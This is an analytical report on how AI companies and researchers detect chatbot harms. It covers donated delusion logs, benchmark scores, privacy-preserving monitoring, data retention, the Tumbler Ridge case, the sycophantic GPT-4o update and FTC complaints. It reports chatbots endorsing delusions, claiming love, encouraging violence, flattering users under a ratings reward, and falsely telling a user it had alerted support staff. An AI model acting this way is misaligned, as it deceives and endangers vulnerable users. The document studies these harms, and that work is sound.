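Nineteen cases are enough to show that a chatbot can endorse a delusion for months, claim to love the user and encourage violence. Companies can also search their own traffic for the specific behaviours in these cases, including some, like the ritual messages, that a tester would be unlikely to invent.

The 19 chat logs can't be used to estimate how common these harms are. The participants came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and all the logs contain delusions because the researchers excluded those that showed no evidence of them. The sample probably misses people who were too ill or too ashamed to take part, or who still believe what the chatbot told them.

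The study also provides little evidence about cause. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have both invited affection and stayed longer. The study had no comparison group of heavy users without delusions. If chatbots flatter those users just as much, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people became ill. The researchers also had no medical records showing who had been unwell beforehand.

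### Turning donated logs into a test

The same research group later used the logs to test other models in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which uses 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 of the participants. For each user message in an excerpt, the model being tested receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. GPT-5.1 then grades the reply for one of 16 behaviours taken from the earlier study. The next prompt includes the original chatbot's reply instead of the tested model's.

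The table shows the percentage of replies with each behaviour. Lower is better, except in the last column.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Enables violence | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 0.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 6.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 4.6 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 9.3 | 30.0 |
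| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 14.9 | 37.4 |
| Replies in the original logs | 85.4 | 81.1 | 14.6 | 28.0 |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but it did much better when the researchers reran it on the same excerpts. They had picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly, and because its output is partly random, a second attempt goes wrong less often. The original ChatGPT conversations may also have included hidden instructions or memories of earlier chats, which the test leaves out. The GPT-4o rerun is therefore a fairer baseline than the original logs, and GPT-5.4 still does much better than that rerun.

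Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4o behaved worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on delusions and relationships, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest in 31.1% of replies, compared with 10.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More step-by-step reasoning made little difference. One measure isn't enough to judge a model, since the small Qwen model rarely endorsed delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm.

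GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies when given only the short excerpts, and in 41.1% when the researchers added the 350 preceding messages. The two figures don't cover exactly the same cases, because only long conversations have that many earlier messages.

The test has other limits. A model that would have calmed the user at the first message gets no credit for preventing what followed, because the user's later messages are fixed. A model may also be continuing a style that GPT-4o established and that the model would never have adopted by itself. The grading method inherits the labelling errors of the earlier study, and 18 people can't represent everyone who develops delusions. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't mean a model is clinically safe.

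### People named in the chats

A user's consent doesn't cover the people the user writes about. A donated chat log might contain details of the donor's sister's money troubles and the name of the donor's doctor, although neither person agreed to take part. *Trust No Bot* (2024) uses WildChat and ShareGPT to study the personal information people disclose to chatbots.

WildChat, ShareChat and the delusion studies used Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds names, phone numbers and similar details. It offers less protection when the events described identify someone, as in an account of a dispute in a small workplace. WildChat also includes hashed IP addresses, each user's country and state, and some browser details. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation to an individual, but they acknowledge that researchers could link conversations from the same user. Linking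 would help researchers study harms that develop slowly, but it would also bring together personal details scattered across conversations.

Long conversations are the most useful for studying delusions but also the hardest to anonymize. Eight researchers checked the *DelusionEval* excerpts by hand. They limited the excerpts to 20 messages partly because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer ones, and they have not released the longer histories. The paper contradicts itself about the short excerpts, describing them as available under a data use agreement in one passage and the evaluation data as unreleased in another. Even careful editing can affect the results, since some of the invented replacement names came with professional titles, which might give a model evidence that it is being tested.

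### Old conversations and new models

Public conversation datasets become outdated quickly. About three quarters of the conversations in the first edition of WildChat were with GPT-3.5, and LMSYS-Chat-1M ends in August 2023. Neither dataset includes GPT-4o, the model in most of the donated delusion logs, so analyzing them could not have revealed GPT-4o's behavior.

A later edition of WildChat runs to July 2025, but its most recent part is unreliable. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, found huge spikes in daily traffic that did not look like ordinary conversation. It therefore uses only data from before September 2024, so it does not cover OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025. Yan and colleagues are still adding newly shared links to their collection, which may help fill the gap.

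Researchers can run *DelusionEval* on each new model, but its user messages were written in reply to older chatbots, mainly GPT-4o. If a future model harms people in a different way, researchers will need new donated logs to discover it.

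## Privacy, retention and human review of conversations

People who donate their chat logs agree to let researchers read them. Most other users have only accepted a company's terms, and many confide in a chatbot because they expect nobody to read what they write. Finding harms requires the details of conversations, a user's history and sometimes the user's name. In the invented case of Dan, an analyst would need to read the praise for fasting, follow it over three months, and match his sister's complaint to his account.

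### What a minimum cluster size hides

Anthropic's Clio protects users' privacy partly by dropping any cluster that comes from too few conversations or accounts. This can exclude rare harms. If a harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000,000 chats, a sample of a million contains one such chat on average, and none about 37% of the time. Any minimum above one would usually exclude the harm from the results.

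Annamalai and colleagues give 50 chats as an example of a minimum cluster size. The company would need a sample of 50 million chats to expect 50 cases of this harm. Processing them would cost roughly $24,000, based on Clio's published cost, and the software would still have to put all 50 cases in the same cluster.

Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster can hide even a large group of conversations. For example, three people with worsening delusions might produce 500 conversations between them, but a system that requires more than three accounts would discard the cluster.

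Companies have good reason to suppress small numbers. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, which reveals that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration. This matters more when the subject is sensitive. Narrowing a cluster to twenty people is a minor problem if they all like swimming, but a much bigger one if they all want advice on ending a relationship. Research on harm mostly concerns sensitive subjects.

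Anthropic plans to raise its cluster minimums substantially for future studies by outsiders. The Imperial College team that audited its published clusters could not identify any users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy breach because many unrelated people use the project. Higher minimums would make both such links and rare harms harder to find.

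To detect slow harms, such as a gradual loss of judgement or a growing delusion, researchers would need to follow the same users over time, which poses a further privacy difficulty. Anthropic argues that an attacker would gain little by combining its studies, because each one uses a new random sample from a different period. It says it would revisit this conclusion if it ever supported such research.

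Privacy checks also slow research. Anthropic reports that its own staff refine their questions over several weeks of repeated runs. The outside groups in its 2026 pilot could not do this with Claude conversations, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Clio's privacy protections are rules of thumb that usually work, but determined attackers may get around them. Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, knowing only each invented patient's age, gender and one symptom. They recovered the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and were almost never wrong when they named a disease. The AI auditor meant to catch private details missed major leaks. The attack worked on a smaller share of chats when the sample was larger.

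Differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a published result. Suppose a company publishes the number of chats about fasting, and the number is 12 with Dan's chat and 11 without it. Someone who already knows about the other 11 can tell that Dan asked about fasting. A differentially private system adds random noise to the count, so it might publish 9 or 14 with or without Dan's chat.

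The formal definition compares two collections of conversations that differ by a single conversation. For any set of possible results:

probability with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The same must hold with the two collections swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails. If δ is zero and ε is 1, one conversation can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. With an ε of 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is very weak protection.

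The formula also shows why such a system can't reliably reveal a single unusual case. Suppose only one chat contains a new harm, so a report made without that chat would never describe it. The probability on the right is then zero, so a report made with the chat has at most a δ chance of describing the harm. Better software can't change this, because a system that reliably reported such cases would no longer provide the guarantee.

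Clio does not offer differential privacy, which Tamkin and colleagues say is difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. Adding noise to a number is easy, but there is no obvious way to add it to a paragraph.

*Urania*, the Google research system that does offer the guarantee, works around this by limiting what the model that writes the descriptions can see. It adds noise to the cluster centres and sizes, and skips clusters that seem too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes a description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation.

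The researchers tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public collection of a million chats, and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio it also found:

| Setting | ε for clustering | Share of topics found | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest privacy | 10 | 72% | About 3,700 |
| Strongest privacy tested | 2 | 8% | About 300 |

When the researchers strengthened Urania's privacy slightly, by lowering the clustering ε from 10 to 8 and also lowering the ε for keywords, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, but the share of topics found fell to 46%. They suspect that the method systematically leaves out some kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. AI judges preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones 62–70% of the time, but when they scored the summaries separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

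The fixed keyword list is a particular problem for finding unanticipated harms. If the list includes "diet" and "motivation" but not "fasting", the description of Dan's cluster might sound like healthy encouragement. Researchers can build the list from the conversations, but to keep that step private, they have to leave out words that appear in too few conversations.

Urania also protects each conversation separately, not a user's whole history. If Dan had 90 short chats about meals, the ε for all of them together could be up to 90 times the ε for one. Protecting the whole history would need more noise, and Urania leaves this as an open problem.

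### Searches that lead back to an account

The safety version of Clio has no minimum cluster size, so it can find smaller groups, and its clusters can be traced to individual accounts. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the safety team can read conversations that Anthropic has flagged for breaking its rules, according to Tamkin and colleagues. Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster alone, because the cluster might include innocent users.

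Anthropic tells users that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a specific person's behaviour. This describes only the research version of Clio, and a user who reads only this statement could easily miss that another version exists.

The safety version is better suited to finding rare harms, but Anthropic built it to act against people who break its rules, and Dan broke none. A company could use the same tool to look for users its chatbot is harming, but staff would be reading the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. The company could limit the intrusion by asking for permission first, though people in the middle of a delusion might refuse or be unable to give meaningful consent.

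### How long companies keep conversations

A company can search only the data it still has. The table compares the three largest developers' policies for consumer accounts as of late 2025, after Anthropic rewrote its terms that August. Business customers have separate terms.

| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to five years if the user allows training, 30 days otherwise | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity |
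| Use for training | Yes, unless the user opts out | If the user allows it; the switch was on by default | Yes, while saved activity is on |
| Human review | Authorised staff and contractors, for example to investigate abuse | Staff, mainly for flagged chats and those users send as feedback | Trained reviewers read some chats, which Google keeps for up to three years |

All three policies allowed exceptions for security and legal reasons. Google kept the chats its reviewers had read even if the user deleted the originals, but separated them from the user's account. Anthropic could keep flagged chats for two years and their safety classifier scores for seven years.

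Keeping conversations only briefly protects users from leaks, subpoenas and curious employees, but it also makes slow harms hard to reconstruct. If Dan faints after three months of planning meals with a chatbot, a company that keeps chats for 30 days has already deleted the first two months. A company that recognises a new kind of harm may also want to know when it began, but the older conversations may be gone by then. Keeping only flagged chats for longer doesn't solve this, because those chats show harms that the classifiers could already detect.

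Users' choices about whether their data can be used for training can also bias research. For one of its 2026 studies, Anthropic sampled usage of Claude Code, its programming tool, only from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. This restriction matters little for a study of programmers' productivity, but a study of distress with the same restriction could miss the people who most want to keep their conversations private.

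### Customers whose data nobody examines

The outside studies in Anthropic's pilot included no data from Team or Enterprise customers, or from API customers, who build Anthropic's models into their own products. Clio's original usage study had similar exclusions. Anthropic also searches some API traffic in safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues say it leaves out certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining any of their data.

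Zero-retention agreements make sense for hospitals and law firms, whose clients have a right to confidentiality. But the people typing the messages may be users of a product that Anthropic's customer sells. Suppose a start-up sells a diet coach that runs on Claude under such an agreement. If the coach encourages fasting, Anthropic has no conversations to search. The start-up may have logs, but only of its own users' conversations, and it may have no safety staff. If ten such apps have the same problem because they use the same model, each company might treat it as an isolated complaint.

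Published rates for consumer conversations exclude such products, so complaints, lawsuits and news reports may be the only evidence of harm from some of them.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

Courts can override a company's promise to delete conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted chat logs as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On May 13, 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

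The two sides then disagreed about a sample of 20 million chats. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only relevant conversations, arguing that almost all of the chats had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026.

The sample was about twenty times the size of WildChat, but the court ordered its release for a copyright case, not for research on harm. The dispute showed that a company's retention policy describes only what the company intends to do with users' conversations. A conversation kept for safety research can later become evidence in a dispute unrelated to the user.

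### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Authorities say that in February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that around two dozen other people were injured.

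OpenAI had found her account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then examined it. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 for breaking its rules. It did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral at the time.

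The ban did not stop her from using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who returned, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public. A ban can also make a dangerous person harder to watch, because the company no longer connects their new conversations with the old ones.

According to Bond, the plaintiffs in the lawsuits that followed give a different account of the decision. They allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the company's global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies that the head of that team was involved in the decision or that political or public relations concerns played any part in it. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, reports that British Columbia's government has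 also sued, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy".

The public has had little chance to judge the chats for itself. In September 2026, Mother Jones described what it said were the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with the chatbot, but The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. No one can be sure what the police would have done with a report in June 2025.

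OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer an account, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

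The letter, dated about two weeks after the shooting, also says that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If the looser rule was already in place before the shooting, rechecking old bans against it might have flagged this account, but a company can recheck bans this way only if it has kept the conversations.

The monitoring software worked in this case, and the dispute is about how people responded to its warning. Better detection would have helped only if the company had also changed its rule for acting on what the software found.

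### Whether companies should have to report threats

Each company largely decides for itself when to call the police. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that only the companies that profit from the products examine their safety systems. A legal duty to report would give reviewers a rule to cite if executives hesitated. 620 CKRM reports that supporters also argue police cannot see conversations that could help prevent attacks.

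A duty to report every suspicion would produce a very large number of false alarms. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot and 10 of them mention an attack that they really intend to carry out. Software flags 9 of the 10, and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, or about 1,000 people. Reviewers then choose whom to report:

| Rule for reviewers | Real attackers reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that are right |
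|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Loose | 8 | 100 | 7% |

These numbers are invented, but any looser rule involves a similar trade-off. Here, the police receive reports on four more attackers and 90 more people who were writing fiction, venting or joking. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on what the police do next. A quiet check of existing records does little harm to an innocent person, but armed officers at the door could traumatise or endanger someone who is already unwell.

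Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, considers reporting every suspicion "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). She thinks a narrower law is possible, but CKOM quotes her as saying its minimum standard would probably not "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI says it already had. Such a law might not have led to a report on Van Rootselaar.

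Companies may also report too much if they are penalized for failing to report but not for over-reporting. The Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* raises the concern that police could then receive private conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that compulsory monitoring and reporting raises problems under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It wants rules on how companies design their chatbots instead.

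People who fear a police visit may stop confiding in chatbots. Someone with frightening thoughts and no intention of acting on them might lose a chance to be directed to a crisis line. Others might switch to an open model on their own computer, where no company can see a warning sign. Reporting users to the police would then reduce the evidence available for finding harms, including harms caused by the chatbot itself. No one knows how many people would react this way, but a rule that finds four more attackers is much less useful if it also leads several others to move where companies can't see them.

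The Canadian government's Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, would create a Digital Safety Commission. The commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Chatbot companies would have to disclose any criteria they have for escalating a risk of death or serious injury to the police, and they would need emergency measures for crises. These requirements are weaker than a duty to report every threat. In early December 2026 the bill was before a House of Commons committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

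Disclosure would at least let outsiders compare companies' rules. It would be more useful if companies also published how many accounts their software flagged, how many their staff reviewed, how many they reported and what the police concluded. Without the police's conclusions, nobody can tell whether a rise in reports means companies are catching more real threats or sending more false alarms.

### The people who read and the people who write

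Each of these decisions requires someone to read the conversation. Tamkin and colleagues list the repetitive and potentially distressing nature of the work among their reasons for having Claude read conversations instead. Software reduces the reading but leaves people with the worst and most ambiguous cases. Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who oversees its investigators, told Bond that reviewers may have to make a decision "they'll think about for the rest of their lives". Kwon was responding to lawsuits over one of those decisions, so his remark is not independent evidence of how reviewers are coping.

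Companies disclose human review in their policies, but users may not know about it. WildChat provides some indirect evidence of this, since many of its users wrote sexual messages or gave personal details even after agreeing twice to share their chats. They may have clicked through the notices without reading them, or felt protected by their anonymity.

A company can't easily learn from its own logs how users feel about being watched. Rowe and colleagues point out that some worries, such as fear of unauthorised data use, don't show up in usage records. People who are worried enough may write less. The researchers found such concerns in Reddit posts, and their list of harms distinguishes several kinds of AI privacy violation that expert-made lists tend to overlook.

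## User feedback, complaints and the harms users do not report

Users can also tell a company directly what they think of its chatbot. The quickest way is to click a thumbs up or thumbs down under a reply, usually without giving a reason. Some chatbots occasionally show two replies side by side and ask which is better. A/B tests compare versions by these ratings and by how often people come back. A user who wants to explain a problem can file a report in the app or write to customer support, and can complain to a regulator if that fails. Detailed complaints take more effort than clicks, so companies should expect far fewer of them.

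### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies also use ratings to train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

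For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal from users' ratings gives the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If the ratings make up 30% of the total score, the honest reply wins by 7.1 to 6.9. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The safety tests that could block a launch were unlikely to catch flattery, because they mostly dealt with malicious users.

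Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI's testers identified the problem. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated users, and that the team opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to favorable metrics than to the testers' doubts.

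The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

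Public complaints worked quickly in this case because the flattery was obvious to people who didn't believe it, but those who did were less likely to complain. In March, before HH existed as a product, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate, but a support desk that sorted messages into complaints and compliments would probably have filed these emails as compliments.

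The problem continued after the public outcry ended. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which Altman's comments implied was also too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### Why approval can rise with harm

A thumbs up records how a user feels about a reply when they read it, and a reply that confirms a false belief can feel very good. Anthropic's disempowerment study found that users rated conversations with the potential to distort their judgement more favourably than average.

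The number of people harmed may also be too small to noticeably affect an average. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version and it draws 20 of them into a delusion. If those 20 love the chatbot and use it every day, they slightly raise its approval and usage figures. Even if all 20 switched from approving to disapproving, approval would fall by only 0.02 percentage points.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with users who enjoy flattery for a day but tire of it after a month. It would help less with someone who believes a delusion for months and remains grateful to the chatbot. Surveys of current users also leave out people who have stopped using the product, perhaps because it harmed them.

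The company also promised to block launches over problems such as sycophancy, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. This addresses the April failure more directly, but it requires executives to give up a popular update because of a concern nobody has measured. Commercial pressure against doing so continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

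Ratings are still useful for finding faults. As OpenAI notes, a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, so staff can look for patterns in low-rated conversations. They could also check a sample of highly rated conversations, especially very long ones, since users may be approving of something harmful.

### Four steps from harm to report

A harm reaches a company or regulator through a complaint only if the user gets through several steps. The chances below are illustrative guesses, and each applies to people who have completed the steps before it:

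1. The user notices that something is wrong (0.3).
2. The user blames the AI (0.3).
3. The user knows where to report it (0.2).
4. The user files a report (0.1).

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.0018, or about one report for every 556 harms. No single step looks very unlikely, but very few people complete all of them. Doubling the chance of any one step would double the number of reports.

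Dan's invented company received 12 complaints about fasting, which at this rate would represent about 6,700 harmed people. If the chance at every step were 0.5, they would represent 192 people, and if it were 0.1, they would represent 120,000. The company therefore can't work out from the complaint count alone how many people it has harmed.

Some complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, come from people who struggled with the later steps. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* prints one from a mother in Utah whose son was having a delusional breakdown. She said ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number for it.

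A user in Pennsylvania thought OpenAI already knew about a problem. According to the complaint, ChatGPT repeatedly said it had alerted human support staff and was contacting them every hour, when it had contacted nobody. A company can't count on users to look for the real complaint form if its chatbot tells them that help is coming.

### How many drug side effects go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the drug side effects that researchers found through intensive monitoring with those that reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median unreported share was 85%.

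A rate of 6% is still about 33 times the 0.18% in the four-step example, but the example's last two steps may be a closer comparison because researchers had already identified the side effects in these studies. Those two steps give a reporting rate of 2%, at the low end of what the drug studies found. The comparison is imperfect because the patient's own doctor may have missed a reaction that the researchers found.

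Even life-threatening drug reactions may go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin peel away. Only 4% reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, about 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Reporting rates can differ so much between places that estimating total harm by multiplying complaints by a standard factor would be unreliable even for drugs.

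Serious harms can go unreported even when reporting is compulsory. Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious drug reactions, including any that put a patient in hospital. *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* (Weber, Bartel and colleagues, 2026) studied four hospitals that had averaged 18 reports a year between 2018 and 2022. The researchers searched admissions for diagnosis codes that indicated a drug reaction, then read 814 patients' records. They confirmed and reported 200 cases, and estimated that the hospitals had about 500 such admissions a year. Checking a record typically took one minute, and reporting a confirmed case took another eight.

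An AI company could likewise search its own records instead of waiting for complaints. However, the Swiss search found unreported cases only where doctors had already connected the illness with a drug and recorded it. It could not find side effects that nobody had recognised, which is the harder problem with unanticipated harms.

Patients' reasons for not reporting adverse drug reactions resemble the steps above. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (2023). Patients often failed to recognise a reaction, didn't know they could report it, or thought reporting would take too long. Some believed that only safe drugs were on the market and that doctors already knew about any serious side effects. Chatbot users might similarly assume that the company already knows what happened because it has the conversation.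 Three of the studies found that people with more education were more likely to report, so complaints may also give a skewed picture of who is being harmed.

Training can increase reporting. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of five studies in which staff attended a teaching session and received a reminder card and a report form. These staff filed about three times as many reports as staff who received no such help and, in four of the studies, nearly five times as many reports of unexpected reactions. The evidence is weak, and none of the studies counted false reports. The review did not establish whether adding a link in patients' electronic records to the report form made any difference, so a new "report" button in a chatbot might not increase reporting much by itself.

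### Harms that users rarely report

Users almost never report some harms, however good the complaint form is, because they don't notice the harm or don't connect it with the AI. To find these harms, researchers need methods that don't depend on users doing either.

If a chatbot tells a woman to ask for a lower salary than it would suggest to a man with the same experience, she can't know this, because she sees only her own answer. Researchers can find this kind of discrimination with paired tests, in which they send the same question twice and change only one detail, such as the name.

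Suppose researchers send a chatbot 1,000 pairs of salary questions, identical except that one carries a woman's name and the other a man's. The chatbot gives the same figure in 940 pairs, a lower figure to the woman in 45 and a lower figure to the man in 15. If the name made no difference, the 60 unequal pairs should split roughly 30 to 30. A split as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments. But the test covers only the details researchers think to change, and real users also reveal who they are through their dialect, interests and earlier conversations.

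Users can trace a plausible error to a chatbot if its effects are quick and obvious. Gizmodo mentions FTC complaints that a puppy became sick after a chatbot gave advice on feeding it, and that advice on cleaning a washing machine left someone with burning skin. But a tenant who gets the wrong appeal deadline from a chatbot may find out months later and blame the court, or may never find out.

In an audit, experts check a random sample of answers against reliable sources. If they find 12 wrong deadlines in 400 answers, the error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. The audit doesn't show how many tenants relied on the answers, so the company would have to ask them.

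When a person becomes dependent on a chatbot gradually, for example by seeing friends a little less each month, no single event prompts a complaint. The dependence may become visible only when the product changes. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* quotes a user who reported shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat solid food after OpenAI abruptly removed GPT-4o. The user's psychiatrist, who had thought the chatbot was helping the user improve, had to adjust the user's medication. The user complained about losing the model and did not describe the earlier attachment as harmful.

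Follow-up surveys can detect slower changes by asking the same people every few months about their sleep, friendships and decisions. The answers are useful even if respondents don't blame the chatbot for any change. To establish cause, researchers would also need a comparison group without the chatbot and a low dropout rate, both of which OpenAI's trial with MIT lacked.

Someone who believes a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe is more likely to send thanks than a complaint, because the delusion feels like insight. Relatives often see the problem more clearly, as the mother in Utah did. Researchers can interview relatives about changes in the user's sleep, spending and behaviour, and compare their accounts with chat logs if the user consents. This method misses people who live alone or hide their chatbot use, and a relative may mistake an unusual but harmless interest for a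 delusion.

**Harms to people who cannot complain.** Small children and people who have died can't report harm. A person in a fake sexual image may not know that it exists or which company's software made it. Companies can let people without an account file reports, and researchers can search records kept by others, as the Swiss team did in hospitals. Both methods depend on someone recognising that an AI system was involved.

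### What people told the Federal Trade Commission

News organisations have obtained complaints about chatbots through public records requests to the FTC. Gizmodo asked for a year of complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly one complaint for every 7.5 million users. FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints about several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The two collections may overlap, so adding them could count some complaints twice.

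Many of the complaints concern ordinary consumer problems. In *Responsive Complaints* (2025), a file published by FedScoop, people object to hidden usage limits, unexpected charges and subscriptions they can't cancel. One lost months of work after accidentally deleting an account, and others were angry that OpenAI had removed older models from their plans. Some complaints have little to do with AI. One person borrowed from friends to pay into a fake job scheme whose web address included "openai", and FedScoop found people who had confused xAI with cryptocurrency services.

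A small number of complaints allege severe psychological harm. Gizmodo printed eight of the more disturbing ones, including one from a user in Virginia who had stayed awake for more than 24 hours in fear of assassination. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that seven FTC complaints alleged that chatbots caused or worsened delusions or paranoia. That would be about 8% of Gizmodo's 93 complaints, but this is only a rough guide because the two figures may come from different sets of complaints.

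Losing data can also be a severe harm. In one complaint in FedScoop's file, a person in Taiwan reported losing everything on several storage drives, including evidence for a lawsuit, after following ChatGPT's instructions.

People outside the FTC can't easily check these accounts, because the agency removed identifying details before releasing them. Some complaints also rely on the chatbot's output as evidence. One user wrote that ChatGPT had admitted to ignoring their privacy settings, and another that three versions of it had confirmed that OpenAI stole their ideas. A chatbot normally can't inspect its maker's internal records, so such statements are poor evidence of theft. They are better evidence that the chatbot has a different fault, confirming a worried user's suspicions.

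The chatbot may have helped write some of the complaints. One from Washington state, about a 57-minute conversation, is presented as testimony "from within the system itself". An analyst who takes its technical language at face value might mistake the chatbot's interpretation of events for the user's.

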